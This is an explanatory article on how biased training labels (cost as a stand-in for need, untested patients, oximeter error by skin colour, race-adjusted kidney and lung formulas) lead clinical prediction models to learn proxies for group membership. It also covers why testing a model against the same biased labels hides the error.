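# Proxy Learning from Biased Labels in Clinical Prediction, and Whether Attribution Can Detect It

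## Background: true outcomes, recorded labels and the two meanings of "proxy"

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate something about their health. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a condition is present now, and prognostic models estimate the probability that something will happen later. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting research on such models, covers both kinds. Doctors and hospitals use the estimates to decide who gets a further test or a treatment. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that found 263 models in obstetrics and another that found 606 for covid-19.

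Developers fit clinical prediction models to past records, and those records contain mistakes. If the mistakes affect one group of patients more than another, a model fitted to the records tends to reproduce them. Withholding group membership from the model does not prevent this, because other facts about a patient, such as address or choice of clinic, often correlate with group membership, and the model can use them instead. This is proxy learning from biased labels. It is easy to misdescribe, partly because the literature uses the word "proxy" for two different things, both of which occur in this process.

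### How developers fit a model to records

A clinical prediction model is trained on a table with one row for each past patient. Most columns hold *inputs*, the variables the model uses to make predictions, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses. (Medical statisticians call them "predictors" or "covariates", and computer scientists call them "features".) Another column holds the *training label*, the recorded value the model learns to predict, such as 1 for every patient whose chart shows low blood oxygen and 0 for everyone else. Training searches for a rule that turns the inputs into numbers as close as possible to the labels across the whole table. Least squares, for example, chooses the rule with the smallest sum of squared differences between predictions and labels.

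For squared differences, the best possible rule predicts the average label of all patients who share a given combination of inputs. The textbook chapter *Classification* calls this rule a "statistical lookup table" and illustrates it with diabetes, height and weight. The entry for people who are 176 cm tall and weigh 68 kg is the share of such people who have diabetes. No real dataset fills every entry, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical methods fill the gaps by assuming some regularity between entries. These methods still approximate the lookup table, which is the easiest thing to keep in mind when thinking about bad labels.

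This procedure does not depend on whether an input causes the outcome. Efthimiou and colleagues advise developers to favour inputs with a proven or suspected causal link to the outcome, since these may carry over better to new settings, but they do not rule out other inputs in advance. An input that is merely associated with the outcome can still improve the predictions. The averages in the table are averages of the *label*, so if the charts are wrong, the averages will be wrong too, however precise they are.

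### The outcome and its record

The *true outcome*, written Y, is what one actually wants to predict, such as low blood oxygen or a need for care. The training label, written Y′, is what somebody or something recorded. (Notation in this literature is a trap. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, write Y for the truth, while in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) a plain Y is the recorded stand-in and the truth carries a star.)

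*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) discusses a dataset in which the label is whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the patient with diabetes, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as healthy. A model trained on this label can be perfectly calibrated for diagnoses, meaning that 10% of patients given a 10% risk turn out to have a recorded diagnosis, and still underestimate the true diabetes risk of racial minorities.

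Random errors in labels don't do this kind of damage. Suppose a clerk reverses 5% of all labels at random. A group in which 20% truly have the condition will then show 23%: 19 of every 20 true cases keep their label, which leaves 19%, and 5% of the healthy 80% add another 4 points. Any other group with the same true rate will also show 23%, and patients at higher true risk will still get higher predictions. Petersen and colleagues note that under random error a model needs more data and looks worse than it is when tested against the same noisy labels, but may still learn the correct dividing line between sick and healthy. Researchers have often assumed that label errors are harmless in this way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* says this may be why they have paid less attention to label errors than to errors in the inputs.

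*Label bias* is error in the training label that differs systematically between groups. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) formally define a label as biased if the probability that it agrees with the true outcome, P(Y′ = Y), differs between one group and the rest. This formula can miss label bias when the groups have different kinds of error. Suppose a record misses 5 true cases per hundred patients in one group and adds 5 false alarms per hundred in the other. Agreement is 95% in both groups, so the formula finds no bias, but the recorded rates would differ by ten percentage points even if the groups were equally healthy. Their verbal definition, a systematic mismatch whose underlying relationship differs across groups, covers this case and is the better one to use.

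Petersen and colleagues define label bias differently, as any label error that is not completely random within a group. Their definition would include missed diagnoses of a disease that doctors overlook equally often in everyone. Such errors do bias the estimates, and *Ground(less) Truth* makes the same point about labels whose error rate depends on the true value. But these missed diagnoses lower everyone's predictions together and create no gap between groups that are in fact alike, so they are not label bias as defined here.

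Li and colleagues point out that, under any of these definitions, nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. The bias is a relation between the recorded labels and something outside the data.

### The same error in an input

*Input measurement bias* is group-dependent error in one of the inputs. The pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, can produce either this or label bias, depending on how its readings are used. Its accuracy varies with skin colour, which the review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* lists among the measurement errors in electronic health records. If developers use oximeter readings as one input among many to predict, say, death within a month, the error is input measurement bias. Li and colleagues mention models that predict oxygen saturation itself so that software can adjust a ventilator.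 In those models the oximeter reading is the label, so the same error is label bias.

Whether a flawed measurement is an input or the label matters because a model can partly correct for errors in its inputs. If deaths are recorded correctly, the lookup table holds the true death rate among patients with a given oximeter reading, even if the reading is misleading. The same reading may indicate a higher risk in one group than in the other, but adding the group as an input gives each group its own correct entry. This does not restore lost information. Breast tissue obscures part of a frontal chest X-ray, as Petersen and colleagues point out, and adding the patient's sex as an input does not recover what the image fails to show. Adding the group does not correct a biased label either. In the diabetes case, the model received race and ethnicity, and its scores were still wrong for each group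 when compared with true diabetes.

Published terminology does not reliably distinguish label bias from measurement bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists label bias under model design and measurement bias under data collection, but one of its measurement bias questions is whether the prediction target was measured similarly across groups. The cardiovascular review treats labelling bias as a subtype of measurement bias. Readers therefore have to check which column "measurement bias" refers to.

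### Proxy labels and proxy inputs

A *proxy label* is a training label that stands in for a true outcome that nobody measured directly. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* explains that developers use proxy labels because the true outcome may be difficult or impossible to measure. For example, health-care costs have been used as a proxy for the need for care. A proxy label can be harmless, but it causes problems when its relation to the true outcome differs between groups.

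Li and colleagues distinguish two ways in which that happens. In a construct gap, the label records something other than the outcome of interest, as when cost is used in place of need. In label measurement bias, the label records the outcome of interest inaccurately, as when an oximeter misreads blood oxygen. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a better instrument helps only with measurement bias. It doesn't affect fitting, because the model is fitted to the recorded labels in both cases.

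A *proxy input* is an input that correlates with group membership, so a model can act on group membership without having it as an input. This is the usual meaning of "proxy" in work on discrimination, and the one used in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025). *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys existing definitions and excludes the other sense, in which a recorded label stands in for the true outcome. Its example uses parole data that record who was convicted again, not who offended again. Tschantz remarks that this could also be called proxying, but that it is not the kind that concerns him.

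Tschantz also distinguishes an input's capacity to reveal the group from a model's use of that input. Postcode might predict race well but have no effect on a particular model's output. The definition of a proxy input above requires only the capacity. Whether a model uses the input depends on the label.

Lawyers have proposed stricter tests. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, discusses one by Prince and Schwarcz, under which an input is a proxy for a group only if all its power to predict the target comes from its correlation with that group. Membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease meets this test, since it predicts life-insurance claims only because members tend to carry the gene. Postcode, as a predictor of loan repayment, does not, because it also reflects income and wealth. Hellman thinks the test excludes too much, and that no definition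 will settle what counts as a proxy without an account of what makes discrimination wrong. That may well be right for the law, but the statistical relations are enough for tracing an error from a label to a prediction.

### A fictional hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a model that estimates the probability that a patient has low blood oxygen. The hospital and all the numbers that follow are hypothetical. Its patients belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and 20% of each group truly have low blood oxygen. The labels come from a device that never gives a false positive. It detects every true case in group A but misses a quarter of the true cases in group B, so 20% of patients in A and 15% in B are labeled as having low blood oxygen.

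The developers withhold the group from the model but include a yes/no input, Z, that records which clinic the patient attends. Z is "yes" for 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The clinic has no bearing on anyone's oxygen, and within group B the device misses the same share of cases whichever clinic the patient attends.

| Per 1,000 patients in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly low blood oxygen (Y = 1) | 200 | 200 |
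| Labelled as low (Y′ = 1) | 200 | 150 |
| True cases missing from the labels | 0 | 50 |
| Z is "yes" | 200 | 800 |

Only 50 labels in 2,000 are wrong, so an auditor who checked overall accuracy would find the labels 97.5% correct. Even so, the bias is large enough to matter. Ceccon and colleagues created the same form of label bias by relabelling a fraction of the true positives in one group as negatives. The smallest fraction they used was a fifth, slightly less than the quarter assumed here. In a set of chest X-rays, relabelling that fifth widened the gap between men and women in the share of real cases the model found, from 1 percentage point to 9.

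Z is a proxy input of moderate strength. Ceccon and colleagues measure proxy strength by training a second model to predict the group from the inputs. The score is the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Z alone scores 0.80. Across Ceccon and colleagues' datasets, the full set of inputs scored between 0.68, for an employment survey, and almost 1, for the chest X-rays.

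The hypothetical hospital is easier to reason about than a real one because we stipulate that both groups have the same true rate, so the entire five-point gap in the labels is error. Someone who saw only the labels, 20% for group A and 15% for group B, could reasonably conclude that group B is healthier.

Whether Z passes the strict test that Hellman discusses depends on the target. Z does not predict true low oxygen, but it does predict the label, and only because it correlates with the group. Within group B, patients who answer "yes" and those who answer "no" have the same 15% rate of positive labels. How does a model without access to the group learn to use an input unrelated to oxygen? And if a doctor examined the model with an explanation method such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, would the doctor learn why the clinic affects the prediction, or only that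 it does?

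## Where biased labels come from in clinical data

The fictional hospital got its wrong labels from a faulty device. In real records, wrong labels also come from billing figures, from tests that nobody ordered, and from formulas that treat races differently. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022) concede in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* that researchers in their field have sometimes treated recorded diagnoses and measurements as facts. Each of these sources makes the records wrong in a different way, and fixing one may not fix another.

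### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Because insurance databases record what each patient cost but not how much care they needed, much of the industry predicts cost instead.

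Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product of this kind. Outsiders usually see only such software's output, but these researchers also had its inputs, its label and the patients' later health, so they could trace where the bias entered. Their data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm uses one year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, detailed costs) to predict total medical spending in the next. Race is not an input. The hospital automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and refers those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

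The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Vital signs and laboratory values also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors enter diagnoses did not explain the gap.

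The scores predicted cost nearly correctly for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the relation between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, although everyone in the sample had insurance. Their care involved less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, mistrust between doctors and patients, and unequal treatment by doctors.

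Comparing average costs would not have revealed this. Black patients had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were considerably sicker, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. As a crude estimate, that is $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Unlike group B in the fictional hospital, the disadvantaged group here had the higher average label, but that label was still too low for how sick they were.

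The paper contains two easily confused results about what a fairer selection would look like. The better-known one is a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which nobody knows at the time of selection, so it measures the size of the disparity, and no real model could be expected to match its result.

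The researchers also tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way, all without race, to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of those at or above the 97th percentile in the total cost model and 26.7% in the chronic conditions model. The top group in the chronic conditions model accounted for a smaller share of all costs, 12.1% compared with 16.5%. Because the patients and inputs stayed the same while the label changed, this is strong evidence that the choice of label produced much of the disparity.

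Doctors' review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

Other common labels have the same weakness as cost. Wang and colleagues examined four models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days, and objected that readmission measures the use of care, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek help as well as on illness. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* makes the same objection to hospitalisation rates. With either label, patients who cannot get to a hospital look the same as patients who do not need one. A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it includes only diagnosed conditions.

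### Tests that nobody ordered

Developers often take their labels from test results. To predict sepsis or a hospital-acquired infection, they label patients with a positive laboratory test as having the condition and everyone else as healthy, including patients whom nobody tested. The label therefore records whether a patient tested positive, although the developers wanted to know whether the patient has the condition. They use these labels because reading charts by hand is too expensive for a large database, and a model fitted only to tested patients might not apply to anyone else.

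*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) analyses what happens when doctors test some groups less than others. Let T be 1 if a patient is tested and 0 otherwise, and assume for simplicity that the test is always right. Then Y′ = Y when T = 1, and Y′ = 0 when T = 0, so every label error is a missed case. The fictional hospital's labels have the same error pattern. They would be exactly the same if we replaced its device with a perfect test and gave it to all of group A's true cases but only three quarters of group B's.

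*Disparate censorship* means that two groups have different overall testing rates, P(T = 1 | A) ≠ P(T = 1 | B). ("Censored" is the statistician's word for a value that exists but that nobody observed.) This need not be a fault, since a group at lower risk may need fewer tests. *Undertesting* compares patients at equal risk. If r is a patient's risk given their inputs, group B is undertested relative to group A when

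∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | A, r) − P(T = 1 | B, r)) dr > 0.

This means that group B's patients are less likely to get the test in some range of risk. The "max" discards any range in which they are more likely to get it, so extra tests for low-risk patients cannot cancel missing tests for high-risk ones.

A group can be undertested even when its testing rate equals another group's. Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B are at high risk, and doctors test all the high-risk patients in A, half of those in B, and nobody else. Both groups then have a testing rate of 20%, so an auditor who compared only the rates would miss the undertesting in B.

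How the groups differ determines whether undertesting makes a model perform worse for one of them. Chang and colleagues measure performance with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. They compute it within each group and also across groups, with cases from one and non-cases from the other. They study three settings.

In the first setting, both groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk for any given inputs. Undertesting one group, however severe, produces no performance gap here because the model cannot tell the groups apart. The cases missed in one group lower the predictions for similar patients in both, so both groups share the harm. Label errors concentrated in one group therefore create a gap between otherwise identical groups only if the model has some way to distinguish their patients. Chang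 and colleagues consider this first setting unlikely in practice, partly because inputs often contain proxies for the group, such as the clinic in the fictional hospital.

In the second setting, the inputs are distributed differently between groups, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. Chang and colleagues assume that doctors test everyone above some level of risk, plus a small random share of the rest. If the lower-risk group has the stricter threshold for testing, the performance gap still vanishes with enough data. The missed cases are those closest to the dividing line between sick and healthy, and the model can still learn to rank patients in the right order.

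The effect of a stricter threshold depends on which group faces it. Chang and colleagues ran simulations with ten artificial inputs and 2,000 training patients. When they raised the higher-risk group's threshold from a level at which doctors missed no cases to a much higher one, the difference in AUC between the groups grew from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and the difference between the two cross-group measures grew from 3.9 to 16.6 points. When they raised the lower-risk group's threshold by the same amount, the differences reached only 1.0 and 5.7 points.

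Surprisingly, in the most severe of these simulations, the group with entirely correct labels had a lower AUC (85.0%) than the other group (90.0%). This is probably because its true cases had inputs similar to those of untested cases in the other group, which were labeled healthy. Label errors in one group can therefore worsen predictions for another group whose labels are correct.

In the third setting, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups but relate differently to disease. Heart attacks, for example, may present differently in women and men. Given enough data, a model that receives the group as an input can still rank patients equally well in both groups if, within each group, the higher a patient's risk, the more likely doctors are to test. That condition fails if doctors look for typically male symptoms in everyone, because the women they overlook may include some at very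 high risk. When Chang and colleagues simulated such mismatches in four of the ten inputs, the difference in AUC between the groups reached 26.6 points.

These simulations also included a case in which the groups were identical but one faced the strictest testing threshold. The AUC was 97.7% for the fully tested group and 83.4% for the other. Identical groups were protected from this kind of gap in the first setting, but the theory for the third setting lets the model use group membership, which apparently removed that protection. In theory the gap should close as data accumulate, but it was still present with 2,000 patients.

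All of these results concern ranking. A model could rank patients correctly within a group and still underestimate the whole group's risk, which would matter to any hospital that treats patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold.

Chang and colleagues compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a public database of admissions to a Boston hospital, widely used to train clinical models. The data covered 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients had significantly lower rates for seven of the nine tests examined, and rates for the other two did not differ significantly. The table gives six of the nine.

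| Share of admissions with at least one test | White patients | Black patients | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% | −7% |
| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% | −11% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% | −4% |
| Blood cultures | 15.2% | 13.0% | −14% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% | −24% |
| Troponin T | 8.7% | 8.6% | not significant |

Some definitions of sepsis include blood culture orders, so a difference in ordering can pass directly into the label. These figures establish disparate censorship but not undertesting, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because they do not compare patients at equal risk. A 1999 experiment by Schulman and colleagues, described by Ghassemi and Nsoesie, provides better evidence of unequal decisions. Doctors who read statistically identical medical files were less likely to recommend cardiac catheterisation,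 an invasive heart examination, when the patient was Black.

Choosing a different outcome helped with the cost label but is less useful here, because the label already refers to the right outcome. The problem is that untested patients have no result. Some methods try to learn from these patients without assuming that they are healthy.

### A device that errs by skin colour

The arterial blood gas test, which shows the largest relative difference in the table, is also the test that reveals errors in pulse oximeters. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the skin and uses the absorption to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. Skin tone can affect this estimate even when blood oxygen is the same. It does not affect the blood gas test, which measures oxygen in a sample drawn from an artery.

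Oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Ghassemi and Nsoesie quote a group of specialists who had tested the devices for 20 years, mostly on light-skinned people, and who thought manufacturers had probably calibrated most oximeters on light-skinned people too. The dangerous result is *hidden hypoxemia*, in which true oxygen saturation is low but the oximeter reading is acceptable. *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a true saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more.

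Estimates of the racial gap vary. Martins and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sjoding and colleagues that found hidden hypoxemia nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. In Martins and colleagues' own intensive care data, it affected 3.8% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. Race is only a rough proxy for skin tone, so comparing patients by race may obscure the difference. Counts of hidden hypoxemia also include only patients who had a blood gas test. If Black patients are less likely to get one, as in the Boston data, the counts may miss a larger share of their cases.

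Martins and colleagues studied how much these errors affect a prediction model. They used 163,396 pairs of oximeter and blood gas readings, each pair taken within five minutes, from 34,252 patients in American intensive care units. They trained two models with the same patients, outcomes and inputs, except that one received the oximeter reading and the other the blood gas value. Any systematic difference in performance must come from how the hospital measured oxygen.

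The effect was clearest in patients whose oxygen the oximeter overestimated by at least three percentage points. In this group, the model using blood gas values predicted 63% of in-hospital deaths, and the model using oximeter readings predicted 59%. When the oximeter underestimated oxygen, the model using oximeter readings predicted more of the deaths.

The results by race were weaker. Martins and colleagues expected the oximeter model to perform worse for Black patients, but the differences they found were not statistically significant. For Asian patients, the F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, fell from 0.55 to 0.51. The experiment shows that misleading readings make predictions worse for the people who have them, but does not establish a performance gap between Black and White patients. Most patients in every group had no hidden hypoxemia, and the models could also use many other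 measurements of how ill a patient was.

In the mortality task, the oximeter's error was in an input, but the same reading can also enter a label in at least three ways. The simplest is when the reading defines the label. If developers label patients as having low oxygen whenever the oximeter shows less than 88%, every patient with hidden hypoxemia is labeled as not having low oxygen. The fictional hospital's device causes the same kind of error, although real oximeters also produce false positives when they read too low.

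Oximeter error can also enter a label through a composite score. Hospitals grade organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which includes a lung component. Martins and colleagues used SOFA scores as the outcome in two of their three prediction tasks. If a hospital calculates the lung component only from blood gas tests, oximeter error does not affect the label. But if its software substitutes the oximeter reading when there is no blood gas result, patients whose oxygen the device overestimates would receive scores that are too low. Patients who get fewer blood gas tests would be exposed to this error more often. Comparing twin models could not reveal the problem, because both would be trained on the same faulty scores.

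The third way is through doctors' decisions. Developers sometimes use a treatment as the label, and doctors who rely on an oximeter may treat patients differently because of its errors. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the difference in mechanical ventilation between Black and White patients passes through oxygen measurements. The method compares the treatment Black patients receive with the treatment they would have received if their oxygen measurements had been distributed like those of otherwise similar White patients.

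The effect on whether patients were ventilated was tiny, with 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points fewer Black patients ventilated in the two databases. The effect on duration was larger, with Black patients ventilated 2.3 hours longer in one database and 7.4 hours longer in the other. A label for whether a patient was ventilated might therefore contain little oximeter error, while a label for duration could contain more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimated path includes true oxygen levels as well as the oximeter's error, and the calculation depends on causal assumptions that are hard to check.

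Better oximeters would not correct the errors in past readings, which models learn from. Martins and colleagues also expected current oximeters to stay in use until better ones were developed and approved.

### Formulas with a race adjustment

Some clinical values are calculated by software using a formula, rather than measured directly or judged by a doctor. Several widely used formulas have given different results for patients of different races. When developers use such a result as a label, the formula itself introduces the racial difference into the label.

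Kidney function is the simplest case. The glomerular filtration rate describes how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The 2009 version of CKD-EPI, a standard equation for this estimate, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The 2021 version leaves race out.

For two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level, the 2009 equation might give 54 before any adjustment. If only one of them is Black, that patient's recorded value becomes 62.6. If developers then label any value below 60 as reduced kidney function, the Black patient gets a negative label and the other patient a positive one. Every Black patient whose unadjusted value is between about 52 and 60 gets a negative label for the same reason.

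A model trained on these labels with race as an input can learn the adjustment. If race is left out, some patients with identical creatinine, age and sex have different labels, and any input correlated with race helps the model predict which label a patient has. Old records keep the adjustment after a hospital changes its equation, so a dataset that spans the change contains labels from both equations under one name.

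This is label bias only if the adjustment makes the estimate less accurate for one group than for the other. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the adjustment as scientifically refuted because race is a social construct, not a biological one. That is a reason to keep race out of a formula, but it does not by itself show whether the formula comes closer to the directly measured filtration rate with or without race, which we need to know to say how wrong the labels are.

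In a lung function test, the patient exhales as hard as possible into a device, and software compares the volume with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Many reference equations also used race, because average lung volumes in population data were 10–15% smaller in Black participants than in White ones. Suppose the reference is 4.0 litres and a patient exhales 3.0, or 75% of the reference. If the reference is lowered by 12% to adjust for race, the same breath is 85% of it. At a hospital that counts anything below 80% as abnormal, the adjustment changes the result from abnormal to normal.

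In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) asked what the race adjustment in these equations stands for. They used data on 159,893 adults from a British and an American cohort, none of whom had recent respiratory symptoms or a history of smoking or lung disease. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants exhaled 871 millilitres less than White participants in the British cohort and 687 millilitres less in the American one. The researchers then added other variables one at a time to see how far the difference shrank.

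Standing height explained 17% of the difference in the British cohort and 5% in the American one. Sitting height, which reflects the length of the trunk, explained a further 8% and 26%. Income, education and exposure to smoke or polluted air added very little once the analysis included these body measurements. At least two thirds of the difference remained unexplained in both cohorts.

The remainder is not necessarily biological. Shah and colleagues point out that current circumstances are a poor measure of lifetime exposure, especially exposure in childhood, when the lungs develop. Body measurements may themselves reflect conditions during growth. The reference group may also include people with undiagnosed lung disease, so the equation would treat poor health as normal. The reference value would then contain the same kind of error that a missing test causes, and so would every label calculated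 from it.

Body measurements can still replace part of what race contributed to the predictions. Shah and colleagues built an equation with sitting height and waist circumference but without race. Its average error for Black participants was lower than that of the race-neutral equation that major lung societies now recommend, by 13% in the British cohort and 24% in the American cohort. Adding race to the new equation reduced this error by another 40% in the British cohort but only 0.9% in the American cohort, so adjusting for race seems to capture different things in different populations. Waist circumference changes over time, which may make it unsuitable for defining a person's normal lung function.

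Withdrawn adjustments can also persist in language models, which learned from decades of medical text. Han and colleagues generated 20,000 fictional patients with random age, sex, creatinine and race, and asked three language models to estimate each patient's filtration rate. They then fitted the standard kidney equation to the answers to recover the factor each model implicitly applied to Black patients. The factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, almost exactly the old adjustment, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is larger than the original, and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is almost no adjustment. A similar experiment on lung function also found racial adjustments.

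GPT-4's estimates were also too high for other reasons. They averaged 111.7, while the 2021 equation averaged 92.7 for the same patients. Only the additional 15% for Black patients counts as label bias, provided the 2021 equation is the better guide. All three systems are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, if developers ask a language model to fill in missing kidney values and then train a clinical model on the results, the old race adjustment could return through the labels, even if it appears nowhere in the hospital's own formulas.

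## What makes a label biased, and why testing against it hides the fault

Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels of patients they kept out of training. Those labels come from the same records as the training labels, so if a device, a billing system or an old formula made the training labels wrong for one group, it made the test labels wrong in the same way. Petersen and colleagues point out that the test then cannot reveal the error.

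### Two definitions, depending on what causes what

In *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) define bias with causal diagrams, which have a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A double-headed arrow means that two variables share an unobserved cause. Here the variables are the patient's group (G), the inputs (X), the true outcome (Y) and the label (Y′).

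Usually the outcome causes the label. Low blood oxygen produces a low reading, and illness produces bills. The diagram then has an arrow from Y to Y′, and the label is unbiased if the group has no other route to it. Statistically, the label and the group must be independent once the true outcome is fixed:

Y′ ⊥ G | Y.

An unbiased label must be positive equally often in each group among patients who truly have the condition, and also among those who don't. The fictional hospital's labels don't meet this definition, because the device detects every true case in group A but only 75% of them in group B. Labels from the clerk who reverses 5% of all labels at random do meet it, although they contain twice as many errors as the device's. Because the definition treats true cases and non-cases separately, it also works where Li and colleagues' formula failed, when one group had missed cases and the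 other had equally many false alarms.

Sometimes the label comes before the outcome. A developer who wants to predict strokes over ten years may be unable to wait that long, and may use blood pressure after one year instead. The arrow now runs from Y′ to Y, and the roles in the definition reverse:

Y ⊥ G | Y′.

Blood pressure is an unbiased label for stroke only if patients with the same blood pressure go on to have strokes equally often in each group. If one group has more strokes at the same blood pressure, perhaps because fewer of its members get treatment for other risks, the label is biased even if the hospital measures blood pressure accurately.

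The same numbers can satisfy one definition and violate the other. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a condition, and the clerk reverses 5% of the labels. The error rates are equal, so the labels are unbiased if the condition causes the label. But among patients with a positive label, 83% of the first group and 68% of the second truly have the condition, so the labels would be biased if the label came first. Choosing between the definitions requires knowing how the label came about, which the table of patients doesn't show.

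The diagrams also assume that, when the outcome causes the label, the inputs affect the label only through the outcome. This assumption fails when doctors order tests according to symptoms. Suppose they use the same risk threshold to decide whom to test, but a larger share of one group's cases occurs in patients below it. A larger share of that group's cases will then go unrecorded, and the label will be biased even though the doctors treat similar patients alike.

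### Fair on the label, unfair on the truth

A model satisfies *sufficiency* if, among patients with the same score, the outcome is equally common in each group. If S is the score, this means

P(Y = 1 | S, G) = P(Y = 1 | S).

Calibration within each group is stricter than sufficiency because it also requires the score to equal the actual rate. A model that gives everyone half their true risk satisfies sufficiency but is not calibrated. The best possible model that receives the group as an input is a lookup table with a separate entry for each group, and it always has both properties.

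Sufficiency matters because hospitals act on cut-offs. If it fails, a single cut-off on the score corresponds to a different level of actual risk in each group. Mhasawade and colleagues prefer sufficiency to measures such as an equal share of positive predictions, because even the best possible model can violate those measures when the groups really differ.

They use sufficiency to give a second, statistical definition of label bias. Let S\* be the best possible prediction of the label from the inputs and the group. The label is biased if S\* violates sufficiency for the true outcome:

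P(Y = 1 | S\*, G = A) ≠ P(Y = 1 | S\*, G = B).

Suppose the fictional hospital gives its model only the patient's group. The model predicts 20% for group A and 15% for group B. These predictions exactly match the rates in the labels, but 20% of group B actually have low oxygen, so every prediction for group B is five percentage points too low.

This model does not violate sufficiency, because no patient in group A has the same score as a patient in group B, which leaves no patients to compare. The model is, however, miscalibrated for group B. The labels are biased according to the diagram, but testing this model for sufficiency does not reveal the bias.

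The violation appears once patients from the two groups receive the same scores. Suppose, for this illustration only, that the hospital adds breathing rate as an input, grouped into three equally large bands. True risk depends on the band in the same way in both groups, and the device still misses a quarter of group B's cases in each band.

| Breathing rate | True risk in both groups | Score in group A | Score in group B |
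|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 15% | 11.25% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Fast | 25% | 25% | 18.75% |

Among patients with a score of 15%, those in group A breathe slowly and those in group B breathe at a medium rate. In both groups, 15% of these patients have a positive label, so the model satisfies sufficiency for the label. But 15% of them in group A and 20% in group B actually have low oxygen. If the hospital orders a blood test for everyone with a score of at least 15%, slow breathers get the test in group A but not in group B, although their risk of low oxygen is the same.

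Testing against the labels also makes a correct model look worse than a biased one. On group B's labels, the biased model, which knows only the group, has a mean squared error of 0.1275, while a model that correctly predicts 20% for everyone has 0.13. Against the true outcomes the order reverses, with 0.1625 for the biased model and 0.16 for the correct one. A developer who picks the model with the smaller test error will pick the wrong one, and collecting more records of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in the choice.

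### The same pattern in simulated patients

Mhasawade and colleagues checked their reasoning on 10,000 simulated cases, half for training and half for testing. Each case had a group, one input, a true outcome and three labels caused by that outcome. Two labels were unbiased but noisy, one much noisier than the other. The third was biased, and their equations imply that it was positive for 50% of patients without the outcome in one group and 90% in the other. This error is far cruder than the fictional device's, so the simulation shows what label bias does but not how common or large it is in practice.

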